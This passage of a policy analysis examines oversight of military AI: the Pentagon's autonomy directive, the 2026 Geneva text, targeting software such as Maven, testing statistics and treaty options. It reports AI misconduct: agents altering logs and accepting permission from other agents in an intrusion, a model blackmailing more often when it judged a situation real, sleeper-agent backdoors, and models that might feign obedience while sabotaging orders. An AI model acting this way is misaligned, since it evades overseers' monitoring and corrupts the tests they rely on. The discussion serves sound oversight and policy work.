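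The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses a different phrase. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and kept this phrase when it revised the policy in January 2023.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon in suitable conditions may have exercised enough judgement by deciding to launch it, which is close to the ICRC's reading of existing law. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use, though it exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. It also requires tests under realistic conditions against an enemy who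 adapts.

The directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so decision-support systems fall outside it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If Maven recommends a building and an officer approves a missile strike on it, the directive applies to the missile but not to Maven. In the memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such software shapes a decision before the officer sees it. They criticise the assumption behind this gap, which is policymakers' belief that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact.

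They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. Their version would make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement, and require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. It would also require lawyers to review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

This would close a gap, but it might add signatures without adding scrutiny, as the reviews before the Belgrade embassy strike did. Naming an accountable officer who has no time to check anything can even make things worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

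Legal review has a similar weakness. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that Lavender could in principle have passed a formal review, because the problem was less with its design than with how the army used it. A review can also become outdated. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey say this change should have led to a new review.

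### The wording agreed in Geneva

The CCW's group of government experts finished three years of work on autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. It adopted a non-binding text by consensus, which means any state could have blocked it.

The wording on control changed. In December 2025, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* explained that this was meant to ensure that weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves comply with the law of war. Presenting the final text a week after its adoption, the chair described a requirement of "control and human judgment", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

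Read literally, the new word order applies "human" to judgement but not to control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended applying it to both. The difference may not matter much, since the organisation's summary of the result, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), describes the text as requiring human control and judgement. But a government could argue that software which keeps a weapon inside a set area is a form of control.

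More importantly, the final version leaves out requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep these requirements, along with tests in realistic and variable conditions, because human control is not meaningful without them.

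The chair said that the measures to reduce risk depend on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon is used and what effects to expect. This requirement was a compromise. Two days before the talks ended, he had told delegates that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the draft would ensure only that a weapon "can be understood" (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). A weapon could meet that standard even if the officer launching it did not understand it.

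Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that the words on control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgement. Türkiye's point about constant control is reasonable, because nobody could steer every interceptor by hand. But if each state decides for itself what control means, the shared wording commits governments to very little. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that in November they agreed only to continue talking until 2028.

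The text is also limited in scope. The chair explained that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It includes a weapon sent to find tanks, because the weapon selects which tanks to attack, but not one sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. Neither the text nor the Pentagon's directive covers software that only recommends targets.

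### Control over a target list

Amoroso and colleagues suggest a separate standard for decision support, under which officers must be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, reach an informed view of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out the bad ones. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel on which Neil Davison of the ICRC said that users need to know the limits that tests have revealed, and need time and other information to check the output. He added that a program that detects the shape of a tank has not judged whether attacking it is lawful at that moment.

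Another panellist, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska, doubted that "control" is the right word for decision support. The word suggests that the person judges independently of the machine, but it may be impossible to separate their influences. It also suggests that an officer either has control or lacks it, when having five hours to decide instead of one could change how he uses the system. Her criticism fits the experiments on human reviewers, whose answers varied with the task and with what they had been told. The term is still useful in law, where somebody has to decide whether a review was good enough.

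Davison also asked whether the law of war sets a speed limit. If checking a target properly takes ten minutes, 20 officers can check 120 targets an hour. The Army could then reach its aim of 1,000 decisions an hour with 20 people only if most targets needed far less checking. Real control over a target list therefore limits how many targets an army can approve an hour, which may be why armed forces are more willing to promise human control than to say how long it takes.

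Better software design could make human control a little more effective. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher on the same panel, suggested that software show several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each, because users would then think more critically than if they saw only the highest-rated one. He acknowledged that an officer may not have time to read it all.

### Control over a loitering weapon

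A loitering weapon circles an area until its sensors find something that matches its target profile, then dives into it. Its user exercises most of his control before launch, partly by setting a time limit. A shorter limit reduces the area in which he has to foresee what the weapon might hit, and that area shrinks with the square of the flight time. A weapon that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 50 km, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If it flies for only five minutes, the area is about 220 square kilometres.

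The type of target also matters. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 version dropped this limit. The ICRC wanted it restored, and gave the example of a bus that had carried soldiers but was back in civilian use by the time of the strike.

After launch, control means being able to call off the attack. Human Rights Watch wanted the Geneva text to keep measures ensuring that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission limits, and that people can deactivate it. Jamming could prevent deactivation, so the limits set before launch have to be strict enough to keep the weapon safe even if nobody can deactivate it.

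These measures could satisfy someone who worries about unpredictable strikes, but not someone who believes a person must choose each human target. Meeting that demand would require a working radio link and an operator who confirms each attack, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

### Control over a capable software agent

Operators cannot approve every action of an AI agent that takes thousands of actions a minute on a military network, so they have to rely on limiting what the agent is able to do. They can restrict which computers it can reach and which passwords it holds, and require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

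Gaube and colleagues write that intervening requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough power to change it. A capable agent could undermine either. Some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion tried to alter logs, so the operator should keep logs on a machine the agent cannot write to. Another accepted permission from a fellow agent, which suggests that approvals should come through a channel only people can use. The command that stops the agent must not depend on software that the agent can change.

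The same paper distinguishes people who watch individual actions as they happen from people who look for patterns over days or weeks. OpenAI's failure to act on early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion was a weakness in the second kind of monitoring. To control a capable agent, an organisation needs to pass such warnings to someone who understands them, as well as have a way to switch the agent off.

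### What a run of clean tests can show

All these arrangements work better if people know how often a system fails. A targeting program that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The "rule of three" is a simple way to estimate how high that rate could plausibly be.

If a program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small failure rates the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, a program that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 trials in a row, so if a program does pass them all, the testers can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

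| Trials without a single failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so after one failure it takes about 470 trials to support a rate of 1%.

How low the failure rate must be depends on how often people use the system. An army that processed 5,000 targets a day with a failure rate of 1% would make 50 mistakes a day, before any human review. For a nuclear warning system, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 could be far too high. A system that assessed its sensor data once a minute would make about 525,600 assessments a year and raise about 53 false alarms. Amoroso and colleagues make the general point that a system with high accuracy in tests can still raise a rare false alarm, and add that checking each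 alarm may use up the time AI was supposed to save officers.

Showing that a system has a low failure rate takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs an hour to establish the right answer for each test case, 30,000 cases would take one person about 15 years. Testing also has to start over for each new model, such as those that replaced Claude in Maven.

The trials must also be independent, and testers can easily overcount them. Three hundred pictures of one tank from one flight may amount to little more than a single trial, because a program that recognised the tank in the first picture would probably recognise it in the rest.

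### When the tests mislead

The rule of three applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a weapon passes 300 trials in the desert, but a fifth of its missions take place in towns, where nobody has tested it. The trials support a failure rate of at most 1% in the desert but provide no evidence about towns, where it could in principle fail every time. Testers can therefore promise only that the failure rate across all missions is below 20.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%). The real rate would probably be much lower, but the desert trials don't show that.

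Testing in more places can reduce this problem, but Assaad and Dorsey doubt that testing can eliminate it, because no dataset covers everything that might happen on a battlefield and no simulation fully reproduces one. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) draws on experience with driverless cars to argue that some hidden failures show up only in real-world tests, and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic for weapons. However, an army in peacetime has nothing like the millions of ordinary journeys that a car company can learn from.

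Random testing can make a program look safer than it will be in war, because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. For example, a program might overlook a tank only when it carries a certain pattern of paint, which appears in one picture out of 10,000. The program would do very well in random tests. But if the enemy discovered the pattern, he could paint it on all his tanks, and the failure rate would rise to nearly 100%. Testers should hire people to attack the software before the enemy does. If those people find nothing, though, testers have no formula like the rule of three for estimating how safe the program is, since the enemy may be cleverer or have more time.

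An adversary may also have tampered with the model during development. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then act against their operators. Research suggests that standard safety measures do not always remove such behaviour. A tampered model could pass 30,000 trials if none of them contained the trigger.

A capable model might also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in invented emergencies. One of them, Claude Opus 4, used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers sorted the runs afterwards, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. If the difference is real, a tester who saw only the runs that the model took for tests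 would have underestimated the rate of blackmail by a factor of about eight.

A model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, and this matters more for some of the three objections than for others. An image-recognition program cannot tell whether it is being tested, so anyone worried about unreliable targeting software can set this problem aside for many systems and concentrate on terrain and the enemy. The problem is close to central for anyone worried about loss of control, because the model most likely to hide a harmful goal is also the one most able to recognise a test. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety, though failing one is still good evidence of danger. Developers can make tests more realistic and keep monitoring the model after deployment, but neither gives them a limit on the failure rate as reassuring as 3/*n*.

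### Who tests American military AI

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 so that someone other than the armed service buying a weapon would judge how well it worked under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 posts, about half its previous size. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would get weapons to troops faster.

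Halving the office leaves fewer people to check test results independently, though it does not halve the testing itself, because the armed services run most of the tests. Khlaaf's complaint that AI companies assess their own systems would have less force if the Pentagon had a large staff to check those assessments.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 also provides for a team to assess AI models and develop a standard method for doing so across the Pentagon. The method was not finished when they wrote, and they wanted more money for testing in the meantime. They warn that the commercial models inside military software may not have been tested enough for security or reliability.

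They also propose "military ranges", realistic simulations in which testers put decision-support systems under pressure and look for misaligned behaviour. Cummings wants physical ranges, along with evaluation methods that countries develop together. A physical range would show more about how well a weapon works in smoke and rubble. A simulated network is probably the better place to test a software agent, because an agent that escapes from a real network can do real harm.

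### Safeguards that serve all three objections

Some measures would help whichever objection turns out to be most serious, so a government can adopt them without first settling the philosophical dispute.

| Safeguard | Unreliable decision support | Autonomous weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Show what the software recommended and what the officer checked | Show who launched the weapon and within what limits | Show what the agent did, if it cannot alter them |
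| Incident reporting | Reveals errors that recur in different units | Reveals strikes that the user did not foresee | Passes on small warnings before a large failure |
| Independent evaluation | Measures error rates, including those of reviewers | Tests whether the limits hold in new conditions | Looks for behaviour that the developer missed or had reason to play down |
| Authority to halt use | Lets officers go back to other methods | Grounds the weapon until someone finds the fault | Cuts off the agent's access before it spreads |

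Records should show what an officer saw and did, which version of the model was running, and what it was allowed to access. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require systems to keep a readable account of their reasoning. This would be valuable, but investigators should compare it with what the system did, because models can conceal their reasoning.

Incident reporting works only if people are willing to report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. An officer who nearly approved a strike on a school might report it under similar terms. Armed forces would have to keep some reports secret, but could share them among units that use the same software. Near misses by autonomous weapons are harder to collect, because nobody may have been watching when the weapon almost selected the wrong lorry.

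Independent evaluators need access to the system as the military uses it. They can learn little from testing the public version of a chatbot if the military version has different instructions, tools and safeguards. They also need to be able to publish the faults they find, or at least report them to someone outside the chain of command that bought the system. Neither the supplier nor the officials who chose the system have much reason to look hard for faults.

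The authority to halt use is the most contentious of the four. The Pentagon objected strongly to the idea that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. That is a good reason to give the authority to an officer instead of a company, but not a reason to withhold it from everyone. The officer should be able to suspend a system on suspicion, because proof may take weeks, and should not be held responsible for every target missed in the meantime.

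A commander also needs a way to work without the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to software may lose the skill to make the assessments themselves. Maven has already replaced several older systems. If analysts no longer practise working without it, a commander who has the authority to switch it off may be unable to manage without it.

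## Where the objections call for different policies

Governments can keep records of how AI contributes to strikes, or let officers report near misses confidentially, without first deciding which of the three objections matters most. Larger measures require more money and diplomatic effort, and a measure that satisfies some critics may do nothing for others. The main options are a treaty on autonomous weapons, a moratorium on AI in targeting, investment in better military AI, and limits on the most capable models.

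### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to negotiate binding rules. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

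Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block them. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). In October, 163 states had backed a similar call in a committee of the UN General Assembly. At least 35 of those states are not members of the convention and have no vote in it.

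Russia had given its reasons in September. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for restricting them in advance. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, which is close to Arkin's argument. He also said that discussing the subject in other forums was counterproductive. Russia can block a treaty inside the convention but not in the General Assembly, so keeping the discussion in the convention protects its veto.

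The United States also holds that existing law is enough. In March its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. An officer could meet that standard by thinking carefully before launch, even if he could not call the weapon back. The Los Angeles Times explains the resistance differently, saying that the leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to build them. Both explanations could be true, since a government might believe its weapons are lawful and also not want them limited.

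The experts will presumably start from the text they adopted in September, which lost its requirements for reliability and predictability. Human Rights Watch reports that it also no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons, and that it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. These cuts are worst for the autonomy objection, because the dignity argument is an ethical one and is most convincing for policing, which the law of war does not normally govern. A treaty based on this text could forbid weapons that cannot spare civilians and still allow an accurate weapon to choose which soldiers to kill.

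Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about unreliable decision support or loss of control. It would reduce errors by weapons that attack on their own, but Maven could still recommend buildings to officers as targets. A software agent that shut down a country's power stations might fall outside a convention on conventional weapons.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Two drones may also look the same when only one needs an operator's approval to fire, but that difference is in the software, which the owner could replace after the inspectors left. Inspectors would probably have to rely on launch records and on limits they can observe, such as whether a weapon carries explosives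 suited to killing people or to destroying tanks.

If the convention fails again in 2028, supporters could negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to consider a procedural route if they could not reach consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. The General Assembly is another possible forum. Either route might produce a treaty that the main arms producers refuse to join, as the United States and Russia refused to join the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty can still discourage the use and sale of a weapon. But Al-Monitor (2026) notes that some European states have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of Russian threats. A ban may therefore lose members when they feel they most need the weapon.

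### Where decision support could fit

Governments have no dedicated international forum for discussing targeting software that only advises. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options but do not choose one, because they think the choice depends on what governments are willing to support.

States could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade discussing how people and machines share targeting decisions, and much of what they have learned would apply to decision support. But they deliberately avoid tying the talks to any particular technology, so they might neglect problems specific to AI, such as how armed forces collect and process data. Decision-support software is also far more varied than autonomous weapons, so delegates would have to either cover only the programs most like those weapons or cover so many that the discussion became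 superficial.

A separate process could deal with data collection, surveillance and human rights, and learn from how hospitals and police forces regulate AI. It would need new expertise, and its members could spend years agreeing on what to discuss. It might also produce rules that conflict with those on autonomous weapons. The Patriot missile system, for example, would fall under one set of rules or the other depending on its mode.

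The remaining option is to adopt no policy specific to decision support and hope that general statements on military AI will influence it too. This is flexible and takes little effort, but the resulting guidance would probably be too vague for an officer to use when checking a target list.

The November outcome makes the first option less likely, because the new mandate concerns autonomous weapons and any member could block an attempt to widen it. SIPRI (2025) had already warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align those talks with wider discussions of military AI. A separate process under the General Assembly now looks more practical. States held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 under an Assembly resolution, and no single government can veto such resolutions. They are not binding, but they could be a step towards a treaty.

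### A moratorium on AI in targeting

Some campaigners do not want to wait for such a process. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June exchanges, calls for a moratorium, starting at once, on every use of AI "as the basis for targeting decisions", whether or not the AI is generative. It also asks armed forces to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force and how this affects civilians. The moratorium would last until states:

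1. keep out of these systems any data that are unreliable, unsuitable or collected in breach of human rights or other international law;
2. ensure meaningful human control of every system used in military operations, at a speed and scale that users can mentally cope with;
3. ensure that people always make informed, deliberate decisions about the use of force, so that life-and-death choices do not become automatic in practice;
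4. require every system to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and are open about its uses and effects.

A coalition of more than 200 groups, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, makes broader demands. According to Landes in *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*, the coalition wants an immediate halt to AI in military targeting, including generating and ranking targets, and full transparency about its use in current hostilities. It also wants binding obligations on technology companies to prevent their AI from contributing to violations of the law of war, and an end to "hollow ethical declarations". Landes mentions no conditions under which the halt would end.

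The legal argument for a moratorium doesn't depend on proof that AI has killed civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers must be able to foresee what their methods will do. An army that hasn't tested its software well enough to know can't meet that duty, even if a particular strike harms nobody. Withdrawing the software after a disaster would be too late. The organisation also argues that an army can't use lack of time as an excuse if it created the time pressure itself. For example, British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and said it cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. An army that chose such a system and then skipped a check because it had only minutes would have caused the time shortage itself.

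This argument is strong against armies that hurry without need. It is weaker as a case for stopping all use of AI in targeting, because the proposals' wording leaves it unclear whether some useful software would be allowed. Suppose an analyst finds a target without AI and then runs an AI program that looks for reasons to reject it. The Human Rights Watch moratorium might allow the program, because it is not the basis for the attack. The coalition's halt, read literally, would forbid it, even though the program could only prevent strikes. Both proposals would be easier to defend if they expressly allowed software that can remove targets from a list but not add them.

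A moratorium would not fix bad data either, such as the old record that led to the Minab strike. But without the speed Maven gave analysts, the force might have attacked fewer places on the first day and given staff more time to check them.

The fourth condition could make the moratorium permanent for language models, because nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers. Khlaaf might welcome that. A government that accepted good test results in place of an explanation would find the condition too strict.

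Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an army was obeying a moratorium. Even Central Command could not establish whether it had used AI to choose the target of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A moratorium therefore requires the disclosures that both groups demand, and they probably have to come first.

People who object to autonomous weapons would gain little directly, since Human Rights Watch leaves those weapons to a separate treaty. People who fear losing control of AI would gain something, because general-purpose models would no longer pick targets. But those models could still run supply systems or carry out cyberattacks, where a misaligned model might do more harm.

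### Investing in better military AI

If the problem with targeting software is that it makes mistakes, governments could pay to improve it. Some of the most useful spending might be on things other than AI. An up-to-date target database would have helped prevent the Minab strike, whichever program used it. Governments could also pay for realistic tests, so that armies find faults before they use the software in battle. Human Rights Watch wants states to develop common testing practices, and warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing software meant for another.

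If armies use better software for more attacks and check its output less carefully, total mistakes could rise. A government could guard against this by limiting how many targets each officer may approve in an hour and keeping that limit as the software improves, so that officers make better decisions without making more of them. Commanders would resist, because speed is a large part of why they want the software.

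Investment would also weaken one argument against autonomous weapons, that they make mistakes. People who oppose machine killing because they think it violates human dignity would see public money spent on making the weapons they want banned more efficient.

Whether military AI spending raises the risk of losing control depends largely on the kind of system it funds. A program that recognises tanks more accurately has no obvious way to resist its operators, whereas an agent that can plan and act across a command network might. Governments that invest in narrow tools could therefore satisfy both Khlaaf and those who fear loss of control. *Mind the Gap* proposes separating military models from commercial ones, which fits this approach, though a separate military model could still be general-purpose.

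Fujimoto and Benz doubt that current safety methods can make the most advanced models reliable in war, where each model's behaviour also affects how other states respond. Even a supplier that can test its own model usually cannot test how it will interact with an enemy's.

### Slowing the most capable models

People who fear losing control of AI want limits on the most capable models before armed forces depend on them. Fujimoto and Benz discuss several ideas that could slow or restrain the development of these models. The former diplomat Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison proposed early talks between the United States and China, and mandatory safeguards such as extensive stress tests of new models before release. A much harsher idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance.

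Talks and tests are much safer than sabotage, which might deter a reckless project but could also start the war it was meant to prevent. A state considering sabotage would have to decide, on uncertain intelligence, whether a rival was using a computing centre to seek dominance or just to train a better chatbot.

An agreement to slow down would still be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons also need large physical facilities and changed over decades, while AI models can change faster than diplomats negotiate. Inspectors could count missiles and agree on the result, but researchers have no accepted way to look inside a model and establish what it might do. Even nuclear limits can lapse, as New START's cap on American and Russian warheads did in February 2026.

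Fujimoto and Benz therefore also consider confidence-building measures, under which states share information about their military AI without promising to limit it. For example, two rivals might tell each other which parts of their nuclear command systems use AI. This could stop one side from mistaking the other's software fault for an attack, though it would not slow the development or use of military AI.

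A slowdown in developing general-purpose AI models would barely affect autonomous weapons. Landmines do not need a large language model, and neither does Israel's Harpy, which circles in search of radars. Decision support could also continue. Lavender was not a general-purpose model, and existing versions of ChatGPT and Grok could stay in Maven even if their developers never released another.

A limit on the pace of AI development would have a mixed effect on unreliability. Armies might keep error-prone models for longer because better ones would arrive later. But testing has to start over with each new model, so a slower pace would give testers a chance to finish. The limit would also have to cover the armed forces, because a rule for commercial developers might leave a defence ministry free to train its own models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI used exclusively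 for military purposes.

| Proposal | Unreliability objection | Autonomy objection | Loss-of-control objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Limits errors by weapons that attack on their own, but not by software that advises | Could meet most of it, if the treaty protects people as targets | Helps little, because most software agents would fall outside |
| Moratorium on AI in targeting | Stops reliance on untested software, if outsiders can check compliance | Helps little without a separate treaty | Keeps general-purpose models away from target lists, but not from other networks |
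| Better military AI | Lowers the error rate, but may increase the number of attacks | Leaves the dignity argument unanswered and may weaken support for a ban | Adds little danger if the tools are narrow, and possibly a lot if they are capable agents |
| Slower development of the most capable models | Gives testers more time, but leaves older software in use | Leaves simple autonomous weapons in use | Addresses it most directly, but is very hard to verify |

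Governments could combine some of these policies. A treaty on autonomous weapons does not conflict with a limit on the most capable models, and neither prevents an army from cleaning up its target database. Two conflicts between the policies are harder to avoid.

### Approval as a way round a ban

A ban on autonomous weapons gives designers a reason to add an approval button. Suppose one operator must approve every shot by 20 drones, and each drone finds a possible target every 30 seconds. He receives 40 requests a minute, so he has a second and a half for each. The drones are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition, but he can exercise little judgement.

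The change could make matters worse. The ICRC's proposals would limit an autonomous weapon to certain targets, a small area and a short time. Once the designer had added the button, those limits would no longer apply, and the drones could search a city all day. The operator could also be blamed for what the drones did.

The button would still make mass killing somewhat harder. An attack with 10,000 such drones would need 500 operators, some of whom might refuse to fire on a crowd. The drones would also need a radio link, so an enemy could stop them by jamming it. A ban that armies evaded in this way would therefore still offer some protection against mass killing, but it would do almost nothing for someone who wants a person to consider each life.

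Landes reports that the Center for International Policy, an American research group, would allow automated defence within tight limits but require explicit human approval for offensive strikes. Allowing automated defence is sensible because incoming missiles leave no time for discussion. The policy does not solve the problem of the 20 drones, because their operator would give explicit approval every time.

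A treaty could count a weapon as autonomous unless its operator has enough time and information to refuse each attack. Human Rights Watch similarly says that life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice. The treaty rule would be harder to enforce than one that only requires the operator to press a button to approve an attack, because inspectors would have to know how quickly requests for approval arrive in battle. But they could test operators with false targets in exercises.

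Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have a reason to care about decision support, even if unreliable software is not their main concern. If decision support has no rules of its own, each tightening of the rules on autonomous weapons makes it more attractive for militaries to have a person approve the software's choices in name only.

### Models that refuse orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and critics of autonomous weapons have long worried that machines would not. Developers could in principle train a general-purpose model to refuse such orders. If a leader ordered drones to fire on protesters, a model that refused might save the protesters' lives. But its operators could not fully direct it, which is part of the loss-of-control objection.

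In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use what they buy, and that a refusal in battle could lead to deaths. Anthropic claimed the right to set limits on what it sold. Some critics agree with the Pentagon that a supplier should not have the final word, but do not trust the Pentagon with it either. Varella cites Jessica Dorsey, Elke Schwarz and three other scholars, who argue that companies cannot be the last arbiters against unreasonable government demands, and that the bar for using AI in conflict should be much higher. Varella wants binding international law to set the limits.

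According to Varella, OpenAI's contract reportedly bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That limit depends partly on rules the Pentagon writes. The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can revise it. Read literally, the contract may add very little to what the Pentagon already forbids itself.

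A model's refusals would also often be wrong. In a hypothetical case, an army gives a model 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful. The model refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones, which comes to nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. Some of those lawful orders could be to intercept a missile.

If a refusal sends the order to a legal officer instead of blocking it, the officer has to examine about 109 orders out of 10,000 and can stop nine of the ten unlawful ones. This seems a much better use of the model's judgement than a veto, at least where there is time to ask. This review would not catch orders that are unlawful because of facts the model lacks.

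Whether refusal threatens control depends mainly on how the model refuses. If it openly refuses an order and then stops, its operators can overrule it, do the job themselves or switch to another model. If it pretends to obey but sabotages the strike, they have lost control of it, even if its reasons were good. During the Hugging Face intrusion, some agents declined to take part, while a few acted to stop others from moving private data. Most people would prefer what those few were attempting to what the rest were doing. But an agent that acts against other systems on its own judgement could do serious damage when that judgement is wrong.

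A developer could therefore train a model to refuse openly and forbid it to resist in any other way. This would give up some protection for civilians, because a government that wanted to carry out an unlawful attack could replace the model, much as the Pentagon replaced Claude. Only people outside the chain of command, such as judges and legislators, could protect civilians without being so easily replaced.

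### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harm

Some critics think that warnings about superintelligent AI draw attention away from the people armies are already killing with ordinary software. Fujimoto and Benz write, more mildly, that AI researchers often concentrate on the long-term effects of superintelligence, and that this focus may not adequately address the immediate problems of military AI. Khlaaf similarly complains that AI companies talk about intentions and consciousness instead of accuracy.

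The claim is plausible, since researchers and legislators have limited time. But Fujimoto and Benz do not measure whether work on one danger has reduced work on the other. Their list of military risks includes escalation, models that pretend to share their trainers' aims, and people gradually losing influence to AI. The last two come largely from the literature on catastrophic risk, so that literature has contributed at least something to their analysis of military AI.

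Support for negotiating on autonomous weapons grew in 2026 even as warnings about loss of control grew louder after the Hugging Face intrusion, so one concern did not simply displace the other. In March, the number of states ready to negotiate rose from just over 40 to more than 70 in a week, according to Varella, and it was around 100 by November. This doesn't prove that either concern helped the other, and support might have risen faster without the distraction. But the talks fell short because powerful states opposed binding rules, not because other states had lost interest.

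Some people also campaign on both issues. Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. After the November conference, he complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", the Los Angeles Times reports. One campaigner is weak evidence about a whole field, but his example counts against the view that the two concerns exclude each other.

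If one concern has crowded out decision support in international talks, it is more likely to be autonomous weapons than superintelligence. The CCW experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026, while decision support had no forum of its own, even though armies were already using decision-support software in Gaza and Iran. Blanchard and Bruun attribute part of the difference to familiarity, since diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade.

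Competition for staff could become more direct inside a small testing office, and the Pentagon's operational testing office has only 46 posts. An expert who spends a month looking for hidden aims in a language model cannot spend that month checking whether an image-recognition program works in snow. The office could reduce the conflict by assigning staff according to what each system can do. A program that only labels pictures would get accuracy tests, while an agent with network access would also be checked for hidden aims.
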